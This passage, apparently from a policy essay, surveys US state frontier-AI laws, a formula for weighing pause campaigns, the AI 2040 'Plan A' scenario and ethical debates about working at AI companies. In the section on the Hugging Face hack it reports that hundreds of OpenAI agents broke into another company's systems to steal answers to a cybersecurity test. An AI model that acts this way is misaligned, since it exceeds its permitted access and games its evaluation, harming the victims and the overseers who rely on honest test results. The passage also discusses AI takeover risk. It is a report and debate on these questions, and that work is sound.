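The sponsors, Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, won back the 72-hour reporting deadline and a requirement that companies describe their safety measures in detail. They also got a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with broad power to write rules, a power no Californian agency has under SB 53. They lost the ban on unsafe releases and the audits, and the maximum fines fell by nine-tenths, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) sets out. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of the audits to months of negotiation under heavy influence from industry. The final law also covers companies by revenue instead of by spending on computing, so it misses developers that have rich investors but few customers.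 Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026. They take effect in January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Same as SB 53 |
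| **Limits on training or release** | Safety protocols and shutdown capability before training | None | No release at "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | None |
| **Compulsory outside audits** | Annual | None | Annual | None |
| **Deadline for incident reports** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
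| **Maximum fine** | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California's SB 53 helped to weaken New York's RAISE Act. Hochul could offer SB 53 as the reasonable version, and Bores said that some in the industry had been presenting it as the ceiling, though he called it "merely a first step". But Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 when there was no weaker law to copy, and without SB 53 Hochul might have vetoed the RAISE Act too, leaving New York with nothing.

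### A hack that nobody had to report

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own agents (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Mission Local reports that about 700 of them took part, trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them.

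Jonathan Snow works at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. He told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The law requires reports of only a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, and the hack started during one. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

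This is a poor result for a law whose purpose, according to Ziosi and colleagues, is to give legislators evidence. Probably the most important evidence of its first year came from the victim and from OpenAI, which chose to publish. OpenAI also chose what outsiders could examine. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident but could look at only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

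Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack, though he was running for Congress when he said so. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, thinks it would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local it would have brought state AI policy forward by about two years. The dates fit that estimate, since SB 1047's audits would have begun in January 2026 and the first compulsory audits in any American state begin in 2028. Nobody can know, however, whether an auditor would have spotted the problem.

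### Did the first law lead to stronger ones?

Illinois, where those first audits will take place, offers the best evidence that limited laws lead to stronger ones. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the hack, so the public reaction to the hack cannot explain the law. It copies much of what California and New York had enacted and adds the annual audits that both had dropped. It passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Dunne (2026) thinks the three laws look deliberately coordinated, with each state adding a layer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

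The audits have limits. They begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and they test only whether a company follows its own safety plan. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could do everything in its plan and still release something risky. He supported the bill as "a huge step forward" and, as a next step, wants outside evaluators to judge whether models are ready for release. Going further than California and New York also carries a legal risk. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, noted that the federal government had not challenged those states' laws but that the audits might leave Illinois more exposed.

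Opposition from the companies has weakened. OpenAI fought SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. It then backed the New York and Illinois laws, which have stronger requirements, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* recounts. In August 2026 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, the stages at which its own agents had escaped. OpenAI would benefit somewhat, because it prefers matching state laws to a patchwork and a duty to monitor models in training would also bind its competitors. Calvin found the company's talk of supporting SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the request.

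Much stronger proposals followed the hack, and several resemble the conditional pause of 2023. In early September Wiener, Bores and the Illinois representative Daniel Didech, who wrote the three state laws, asked the leading companies for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework. The companies would negotiate it jointly and outsiders would verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). OpenAI wants a national law that includes a pause mechanism. Fortune (2026) reported that after a new OpenAI model, Astra, crossed a threshold for dangerous hacking ability, the company stopped some internal work on it until it had stronger security controls. This was also a conditional pause, but OpenAI set the condition and judged for itself when to stop.

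California may take that judgement away from the companies. In September Newsom signed two bills to build a profession of independent AI auditors. In November his administration recommended state safety standards, compulsory outside testing during training and before release, and emergency shutdown orders. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

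On 7 December, California legislators introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). One bill, from Bonta and Senator Josh Becker, would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving companies can use for self-improvement. Focal News, a small local site, reports in *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) that the companies would also have to submit monthly safety reports for independent verification.

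Under that bill, the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. This supports the claim that limited laws build agencies, since SB 53 had already put the office in charge of incident reports. Michael Chen, one of Ziosi's co-authors, has since joined the office. In August, though, it had told legislators that the largest AI incident of the year fell below its threshold.

### The reply from campaigners for a halt

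Campaigners for a halt can point out that none of the three state laws stops a company from training a more powerful model, and that the companies are still racing, though they publish documents about it. Campaigners also fear that legislators who have passed something will think they have dealt with the problem, and there is some sign of this. At the signing in Illinois, Didech said that governments had made earlier technologies safe "not by banning the technology" but by building safeguards. When Mission Local asked about the hack, Newsom's spokesperson replied that the question ignored SB 53. But two months later his administration recommended far stronger rules, so if Newsom did think the problem was dealt with, he soon changed his mind.

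Legislators who write limited laws may also not want a halt. Wiener has stopped short of calling for a pause on AI development because, he says, "the genie is out of the bottle" and anyone can already download open models. An advocate who backs his bills as steps towards a global pause should not assume that he shares that goal.

It is hard to tell whether the first laws created demand for stronger ones or exhausted it, because the hack would have increased that demand anyway. Congress had passed no law of this kind, yet its members also proposed strong measures in 2026. In July Congressman Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced a bill to require kill switches. Sanders and Casar proposed their ban in September, in response to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Common Dreams.

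The December bills will be a better test. If most of the legislators who voted for SB 53 support the caps, and the caps survive negotiation with the companies and the governor, then SB 53 at least did not get in the way. If opponents argue that SB 53 is enough, or the final text replaces the caps with another reporting duty, the campaigners' reading looks more plausible. New York will be a second test, because from January 2027 its new office can consider additional reporting requirements without another vote in the legislature, unless Congress overrides the state laws first. If the office never uses this power, that would be a bad sign for people who expect agencies to do more over time.

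A survey experiment could test the effect on voters more directly. Researchers would tell half of a random sample that their state already has an AI safety law, tell the other half nothing, and ask everyone about a stricter one. If the first group were much less interested, advocates would have to count that as a drawback of every limited measure they win.

Even good results on all these tests would not solve the problem of speed. Nearly four years will have passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the first compulsory audit in Illinois, and that audit will only check whether a company has followed its own plan. Someone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s can accept that pace, but someone who expects it by 2028 cannot, even if she agrees that each law makes the next one easier to pass.

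## How the odds of a halt and the value of the fallback decide the choice

People who judge by results can still disagree about whether to campaign all-out for a halt, often because their estimates differ. They may disagree about how much a campaign would raise the chance of a global pause. They may also disagree about the fallback, meaning what happens, and what safety work people can still do, if governments never agree to pause. Few of them state their estimates, so a disagreement about probabilities can sound like one about courage or realism.

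### When a campaign is worth it

Let p be the chance of a global pause without the campaign. Let a be the chance of a good outcome if there is a pause, and c the chance if there isn't. "Good" here means that people survive and keep control of AI. Without the campaign, the overall chance of a good outcome is

pa + (1 − p)c

The campaign raises the chance of a pause by d. It may also make the fallback worse, for instance because lawmakers stop listening to smaller requests or because donors move money away from technical research. Call that loss e. The overall chance is now

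(p + d)a + (1 − p − d)(c − e)

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves d(a − c) − (1 − p − d)e, so the campaign is better when

d(a − c) > (1 − p − d)e

The left side is the extra chance of a pause, multiplied by how much better a pause is than the fallback. The right side is the damage to the fallback, multiplied by the chance that the world ends up relying on it.

Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.10, a = 0.9, d = 0.05 and e = 0.03. The right side is then 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.0255. For an optimist about the fallback, with c = 0.6, the left side is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, so the campaign is the worse choice. For a pessimist, with c = 0.2, the left side is 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035, so the campaign is the better choice. The two options are equally good at c = 0.39.

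The table gives the overall chance of a good outcome with the same p, a and d. The last two columns assume that a campaign does not affect the fallback or improves it.

| Fallback (c) | No campaign | Campaign, e = 0.03 | Campaign, e = 0 | Campaign, e = −0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 63.0% | 62.0% | 64.5% | 67.1% |
| 0.39 | 44.1% | 44.1% | 46.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.20 | 27.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 33.1% |

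If e is zero or negative, the campaign is the better choice for anyone who thinks a pause is even slightly better than the fallback, so the optimist and the pessimist agree on the choice.

The chance of a pause, p, matters little. Lowering it from 10% to 1% would only reduce the break-even value of c from 0.39 to about 0.34. The objection that a pause will never happen is therefore weak unless it also means that campaigning can't change the odds. Carlsmith makes this point in a footnote, arguing that the case for campaigning depends on how far effort moves the probability and how that compares with what the same effort would achieve elsewhere.

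### The AI Futures Project's numbers

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario called Plan A that it describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, each country inspects the other's sites, and all new training stops while the two countries set up better checks. Training resumes slowly in 2030, with nearly all research made public, and stops again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. To discourage cheating, China puts its new data centres in Canada and America puts its own in Mongolia, where the rival's army can easily reach them.

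The group that wrote the plan gave it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarised an interview with the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo. *What Is AI 2040?*, a column by a Japanese consultant, Hamamoto (2026), reports a range of 3–15% from the project's own comparison of plans. The group thinks a race at nearly full speed is the most likely path, at 25–50%.

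In that comparison, Eli Lifland estimated the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 72% under Plan A and 25% in a race. He put the chance between 40% and 50% for sabotaging China, regulating only at home, or having the leading company spend some of its lead on safety. Weighting these alternatives by the midpoints of the authors' ranges gives a c of roughly 0.35. A campaign that added five percentage points to the chance of Plan A could then lower the fallback's value by about two points before it did more harm than good. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise estimates, so these figures show only the rough scale.

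Even the co-authors disagree about the fallback. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding takeover in a race, and Ryan Greenblatt gives 55%. MIRI's view is closer to Kokotajlo's. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all the futures it considers except the one where governments build the means to halt AI and can use them.

People at the other extreme don't expect superintelligence soon, or don't think it would be nearly all-powerful. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found Plan A so implausible that he was unsure where to start. For people like him, c may be close to 1 and a pause has little benefit. The blogger TheZvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks superintelligence probably is coming soon, but agrees that people who don't should oppose the plan and say so.

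### Would rival states stop?

The most common argument for a low p is that each state does best to race whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith gives an example in which this is false. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You should race if the rival is racing, but if it is holding back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may not be worth that. It is then stable for both sides to race or for both to hold back, and which one happens depends on what each expects the other to do. Saying that China will certainly defect could therefore help cause it to defect. Carlsmith admits that the example fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger.

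Roussel and colleagues define "believing in the danger" more exactly. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If two states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, their formulas imply that each will join a mutual pause once it thinks a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. It will pause alone only if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 8.9 times as bad. When the result of the race is harder to predict, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 for a mutual pause and 2.2 for pausing alone.

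When one state is well ahead, the leader may want to pause while the laggard sees its chance to overtake.

These thresholds look low to anyone who takes extinction seriously, but the model favors a pause by assuming that it removes the risk completely. The model also treats each state as one person choosing once, although a president facing an election in two years may choose differently from "the United States". Some of the paper's evidence that governments are becoming more worried is out of date, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

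Critics of Plan A doubt the politics more than the game theory. Some say that America or China would never agree to it, and some say its chip tracking amounts to a surveillance state. Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules resemble those for factories and pharmacies handling Xanax. But he concedes that banning new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be a real loss of freedom.

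### How much would a pause gain?

A pause that some developers evade, or that collapses, might gain very little. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who cheated with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Research would probably slow down during a pause, so catching up may take longer. Carlsmith also thinks the first few years of a pause, which a large coalition could probably manage, would be the most valuable for safety research.

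Delay also does harm, even if the pause eventually ends. People die whom new medicines might have saved, and the world stays exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of death at 0.75% a year and the risk of a non-AI existential catastrophe at about 0.1% a year. On those figures, a pause is worth continuing as long as each year reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point. Carlsmith expects that to be easy for some years, though maybe not for decades.

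The AI Futures Project recommends a slow restart because it expects an indefinite shutdown to collapse within a decade or so. Until then, safety researchers would have only old models to study, and Kokotajlo warns that the new race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Nate Soares of MIRI fears the restart more, because he expects people working with AI on alignment (making its goals match what people want) to settle on wrong answers. He still sees some hope in trying Plan A, since it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut everything down.

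Anyone who expects a quick collapse should use a low value for *a*. If *a* is below *c*, a campaign for a pause fails the test however successful it is, unless it also improves the fallback.

### What would a campaign change?

The forecasts leave out d and e, the two numbers that describe the campaign, but Lifland's figures show what an e of 0.03 might look like. Regulation at home without a deal with China scores 45%, against 25% for a race. If a campaign lowered or raised the chance of such regulation by 15 points, the value of the fallback would therefore fall or rise by three points.

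Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. If that is right, campaigners for a global pause and supporters of domestic limits want many of the same laws, so even a failed campaign for a pause could leave some of those laws in place.

The forum post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* (October 2025) says that far more funding goes into making the race safer than into stopping it, so an extra dollar for stopping it might do more good, even if the donor has more hope in making it safer. This is a good argument for shifting some money but not all of it, because e grows as the fallback loses its best people. Carlsmith objects to advocates who want to abandon technical work altogether, because that work makes the difference in some realistic futures, with and without a pause. Alexander's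 argument against unilateral stops also relies on the value of the fallback.

### Waiting for an accident or for mass unemployment

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that preventing small AI accidents may be a mistake, because a complacent public will never support a ban. They suggest allowing such accidents and using them to win a ban. In terms of the formula, they would accept a worse fallback in exchange for a larger d.

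In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to raise the risk of serious harm for such an uncertain gain. They also doubt that doing so would work, because companies can dismiss a small accident as a glitch they will fix, and a huge one may come too late. There may be no warning if a dangerous system behaves well until it is strong enough that it no longer has to.

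The Hugging Face hack supports both sides a little. Legislators proposed much stronger rules after it, but it happened without safety advocates having to allow it. Preparing to use an accident, as PauseAI does, doesn't weaken the fallback.

Sterri and Skjelbred prefer to use mass unemployment to build pressure for a ban on frontier research. If AI replaces workers quickly in many countries at once, they argue, unions and small businesses could force governments to act. If it replaces them gradually, workers may blame themselves and governments can buy them off. In the short run, this strategy might mean speeding up automation and opposing policies that soften its effects, such as a basic income.

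The plan has a practical flaw, which Sterri and Skjelbred partly admit. Workers won't trust leaders who did nothing to protect them, so one group of advocates would have to hasten the layoffs while another organised the workers who lost their jobs. This arrangement would probably have to stay secret. Sterri and Skjelbred also warn that sudden unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make an international ban harder.

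The job losses may also come too late. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that AI companies need profits to keep their investors, so they will have to automate ordinary work before their models threaten human survival. Kokotajlo instead sees the companies "automating their own jobs first". His median forecast for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. In Plan A, employment doesn't fall to 8% of Americans until 2036–37, years after the deal.

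### If there is little time

Alexander says nobody expects governments to adopt Plan A immediately. In the scenario, it stays outside mainstream politics until 2028 or 2029. If Kokotajlo's median is right, AI research has an even chance of being fully automated before the year of the deal.

Coalitions take years to build, but a campaign can annoy legislators in its first week. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the decisive moment comes before the campaign has affected the odds of a pause. In the illustrative example, d then falls from 0.05 to 0.025, while e stays at 0.03. The campaign is now the worse choice even for someone who thinks the fallback is hopeless. In this case, short timelines count against demanding an immediate halt, although they are usually used to argue for it.

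Short timelines also weaken the case for laws like the one in Illinois, whose first compulsory audits begin in 2028. If time is that short, little is lost when a halt campaign spoils the next such law. A smaller e could reverse the result again. The safest choice is work that would make a pause easier to agree quickly and is useful without one, such as building devices to verify what data centres are doing, tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers. Alexander likewise recommends low-risk, reversible steps for now.

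### What the formula leaves out

The formula has only two outcomes, so a world that avoids AI takeover but ends up under a dictator counts as a success. Lifland estimates that Plan A has a 72% chance of avoiding takeover but only a 42% chance of leading to a great future. Someone who fears that a pause would concentrate power should use the chance of a great future rather than the chance of avoiding takeover. The formula also treats its quantities as independent, but governments are more likely to pause if the danger has become obvious. The fallback is probably worse than average in those futures, which would make a campaign more valuable than the averages suggest.

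Most importantly, the formula leaves out what people are morally allowed to do to each other. Sterri and Skjelbred defend their strategy partly by saying that firms are normally allowed to replace workers with machines if they give notice. But a firm that does this doesn't need its workers to suffer, whereas the strategy relies on their distress: "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion." An advocate could believe that the strategy would raise humanity's chances by a percentage point and still refuse to take part.

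She might refuse to lie for the same reason, even if a lie would win more votes for a pause. And if she worked at an AI company and believed it was wrong to build something that might kill everyone, she would not need to estimate c before she stopped.

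## Dirty hands and whether to keep working at AI companies

A safety researcher at a frontier AI company may think that her employer is doing something wrong, and that it would do it more dangerously without her. If she judges by results, she should probably stay, but that doesn't mean she is blameless. Michael Walzer thought that politicians are often in this position, and that the right choice can leave a person guilty.

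### The candidate and the ward boss

In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) imagines a decent man running in an election he ought to win. To win, he must make a deal with a dishonest ward boss (a local party organiser who can deliver votes) over who will get the contracts for building schools over the next four years. The candidate doesn't want to think about the deal, so he puts off his aides and refuses to work out what it would do for his campaign.

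Walzer says the candidate should make the deal if enough is at stake in the election. He could have kept his hands clean by not running, but by running he committed himself to everyone who thinks the election is important. He owes it to them to do what it takes to win, within rational limits.

The deal is still wrong, even if the candidate wins, because it is dishonest and corrupts the people involved. Walzer doesn't count every kind of reluctance as a moral objection. If the candidate only feels unclean at the thought of bargaining with this boss, his feelings don't matter much. But he has moral reasons to hesitate if some of his supporters back him because they think he would never make such a deal, if he suspects that his own ambition makes it tempting, or if he fears that deals like this will keep him from later doing what he is running to do.

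Walzer wants this man to make the deal "because he has scruples about it". The candidate believes that making it leaves him guilty, and Walzer thinks he is right. A politician's willingness to admit and bear his guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is neither too good for politics nor too bad for it. "It is by his dirty hands that we know him," Walzer writes. Someone who was only moral would have refused the deal, and someone who was only a politician would pretend that his hands were clean. In Walzer's harsher example, a new leader believes that torture is always wrong but orders it anyway, because a captured rebel probably knows where some bombs are hidden.

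### Can the right act leave anyone guilty?

Two utilitarian philosophers, R. B. Brandt and R. M. Hare, had recently denied that such dilemmas exist. Brandt argued that proper calculation will always show either that one course is right or that it doesn't matter which we take. Hare thought people get confused when simple principles they learned as children clash with more careful moral thinking, which ought to settle the matter. On either view, a candidate who makes a justified deal has overcome an inhibition and could even be proud of doing so.

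Utilitarians can still find a use for guilt, because people who feel bad about breaking rules break them less often. On this view, it is good if a decent man feels guilty even when he has done nothing wrong. Walzer's reply, the strongest part of his article, is that this guilt is useful only in people who don't accept the utilitarian explanation of it. Once a man is convinced that he did no wrong and that his guilt is just a helpful habit, he has little reason to keep feeling it.

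The reply shows that utilitarians can't easily keep the feeling of guilt while denying that anyone is guilty, but it doesn't show that the candidate is guilty. Kai Nielsen, one of the critics discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, calls the idea of dirty hands a confusion. He says that a person who faces two evils should choose the lesser, and that feeling guilty is different from being guilty. Absolutists reject the idea for the opposite reason. If torture is never permissible, the leader should not have ordered it, and there was no right act to feel guilty about.

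Walzer later became much stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes him as saying that dirty hands are not permissible unless the survival of a whole community is at stake. A threat of human extinction would clearly meet that standard, though the ward boss case would not. His stricter standard doesn't help much with AI, because people who want to build it first and people who want to stop them can both say they are preventing a catastrophe.

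If Nielsen is right, a safety researcher can stay at an AI company with a clear conscience as long as staying is the lesser evil, but if Walzer is right, she has a continuing reason to look for a way to make staying unnecessary.

### Who sets the price

Walzer's complaint about Weber also applies to company leaders. Weber's responsible politician does wrong for good ends and suffers for it, but he alone decides how much. Walzer calls this figure a "suffering servant" and says we often suspect him of hypocrisy or masochism. He preferred the terrorists in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who kill and then accept execution, because they commit a definite wrong and receive a definite penalty that they don't set for themselves. He admitted, though, that almost nobody is in a position to punish politicians this way.

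In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei recalls "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He may well be sincere, but outsiders can't check, and his doubts don't limit what his company does. He also proposes that governments should be able to block the training or release of a dangerous model. This would take some of the decision out of his hands, which is closer to what Walzer wanted, though it isn't a punishment. Ordinary penalties are not much use against the worst risk, human extinction, because nobody would be left to impose them.

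Amodei also differs from Walzer's candidate in that nobody elected him. The candidate gets his hands dirty for supporters who chose him and can vote him out, while most of the people Anthropic's models put at risk have no say in what it builds. A legislator who backs a weak AI bill to get a better one later is much more like the candidate.

### George and the keener chemist

Walzer's argument is mainly about people who have chosen to hold power. Politicians often say they have no right to keep their hands clean, and he thinks this may be true of them. He is less sure it is true of everyone else. He writes that we probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might have to do terrible things, and he compares it to the legal right not to incriminate oneself. Good people may sometimes give up this right, but they will be "in no hurry" to do so.

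This is a good reply to the claim that a talented student concerned about AI has a duty to join Anthropic. It applies less well to people who already work there, because they may have made promises and taken on responsibilities, as the candidate had. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was in their position when he left the Manhattan Project.

*A Critique of Utilitarianism*, which Bernard Williams also published in 1973, contains the best-known example of someone deciding whether to take such a job. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no work. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes these weapons. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without him, and if he refuses, the job will probably go to a chemist who has no such scruples and will push the research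 along faster.

A utilitarian will say that George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams thought many people would doubt whether this could be the right answer. He objected that utilitarianism makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. He also objected that it requires George to drop a commitment he has built his life around, just because somebody else's plans have changed which choice has the best consequences.

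People who work at AI companies often use the colleague's argument that a keener rival would otherwise take the job, but it fits some of them badly. George would do good in the laboratory because he would be slow and unenthusiastic, and AI companies don't hire people like that to train their models. An engineer who is very good at making models more capable can't defend her job this way, because she advances the work faster than a replacement would. The argument works better for a safety researcher if her replacement would be less careful or the company would leave her post empty.

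Williams's objection has a weakness too. If George's refusal sped up the weapons' development, other people would suffer for his integrity, and some of them might reasonably ask why his commitments should count for more than their lives. With AI the stakes are larger, and the possible victims would include the person who refuses and their children.

### Degrees of complicity

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a more detailed way to judge people in George's position. They treat complicity, or contributing to someone else's wrongdoing, as a matter of degree. A helper is more to blame if the wrong is worse, if she helps freely, if she knows what she is contributing to, if she shares the wrongdoer's purpose, and if her help matters more to the result. Her help matters more if the wrong could not have happened without it,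 or if nobody can undo its effects.

They don't conclude that people must always refuse to be complicit. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid workers ran clinics in refugee camps that the killers partly controlled. Their supplies helped the killers but also kept refugees alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses similar cases and reports Jennifer Rubenstein's view that such workers have "spattered hands" rather than dirty ones, because they don't intend the harm and others cause most of it.

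If building superintelligence now is wrong, an engineer who runs pretraining scores badly on nearly every measure. She knows what the model is for, she could easily find other work, and she shares the company's aim of making models more capable. A security engineer who stops thieves from copying the model scores much better because her work mostly prevents harm, though it also protects the company's lead.

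Alignment research is harder to classify. It may prevent a disaster, but it also makes models reliable enough to sell, and having good safety researchers helps a company hire other staff. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Presumably some of those recruits now make its models more capable. So an alignment researcher at Anthropic contributes to the race even if she never works on a training run, although much less than a pretraining engineer does.

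### Alexander against stopping alone

In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander started a long argument by naming and opposing a strategy that he called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", or SURA. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes the definition. Supporters of SURA, as Alexander describes them, think that the only ethical course is to stop and warn others, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". He attributes three demands to them:

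- AI companies that take alignment seriously must stop, whether or not they expect others to keep racing.
- Employees who take it seriously should quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its competitors.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI development, even if a rival such as China carries on.

The second demand would apply equally to the pretraining engineer and the alignment researcher. If complicity comes in degrees, we have reason to resist treating them alike.

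Alexander's first choice is a global pause. His second is a pause that the companies most concerned about alignment arrange among themselves. His third, which he calls Plan C, is for those companies to stay ahead and do as much safety work as possible before less careful rivals catch up.

Alexander's main objection is that SURA would wreck the fallback. He thinks a global pause probably won't happen, so many of the futures in which people survive are ones where careful companies did good work during a race. If those companies close or lose their most worried staff, the race continues without them. In the fallback formula, SURA has a large e. He also thinks SURA would make a global pause less likely.

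*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander gave several analogies. He thinks that both main American parties lie constantly, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out halfway through a race. He thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender, or good people to desert its army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons by treaty, but he doesn't want one country to do so while its enemies keep theirs. He hates Twitter but stays on it because he thinks bad people would dominate the discussion if honest people left.

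The war analogy is the most useful to employees because it covers soldiers and arms makers as well as governments. But Alexander takes for granted that AI employees are in a similar position to people fighting a war. An engineer at a careful AI company is building the kind of system she fears from a careless one, whereas a Ukrainian soldier isn't doing what he fears from the Russians.

### Do resignations damage the fallback?

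Mowshowitz accepts more of Alexander's case than the title of his post suggests. He agrees that a global pause would be best and probably won't happen, and that the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes. But he says it doesn't follow that each person should prepare for both. Some people can campaign, some can quit and some can stay, and one more resignation may help even if everyone resigning would be a disaster.

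He also thinks most of these efforts help with both a pause and the fallback, though not equally. Campaigners educate politicians to help bring about a pause, but informed politicians are also useful in a race. Extreme forms of SURA could damage the fallback, but Mowshowitz expects reasonable ones to improve it slightly, though he admits the direction of the effect is unclear. He thinks e in the fallback formula is probably negative for the next few resignations. If so, the choice no longer depends on how hopeful anyone is about the fallback.

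Mowshowitz is more confident that people who quit while raising the alarm make a difference, and the events of September 2026 give him some support. An Anthropic employee, apparently Jacob Coxon, quit over safety, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Days later, on 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. By 14 September the leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call (Gibson, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, 2026).

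Amodei's 3,800-word essay laid out a plan for embedded evaluators, government pacing and talks with China. The timing suggests that the resignation may have prompted it, but the reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer. He probably didn't write the essay in three days, so the resignation may have affected when he published more than what he said. He still rejected a halt, so nobody can credit the resignation with achieving one.

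Amodei's account of how Anthropic influences its rivals gives Mowshowitz better support. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says that after a few such conversations, the other companies almost always become much more interested in those practices. If companies respond so strongly to the reasons candidates give for choosing a rival, they should also respond to the reasons employees give for leaving, and an employee who quits quietly gives up most of that influence.

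A researcher can quit in protest only once, but if she stays, she can object to one decision after another as long as someone listens to her. The case for quitting is therefore strongest when she has already objected and nothing has changed.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Irving says that Alexander's argument works only against a weak version of the unilateral stop. In the version Irving defends, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on capabilities too. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. If others don't pause, it starts training again.

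Most of Alexander's objections don't apply to this, because the company survives, keeps its safety researchers and has a plan for what to do if the race continues. In his war analogy, the company has offered a ceasefire that lapses if the other side keeps shooting, rather than a surrender.

Alexander would prefer companies to promise to pause if others do. Irving doubts that this is easier than pausing alone, even though nobody has to go first. To keep such a promise, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really stopped and what they will do next, and companies rarely act on evidence like that. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, and work out a common definition with others later.

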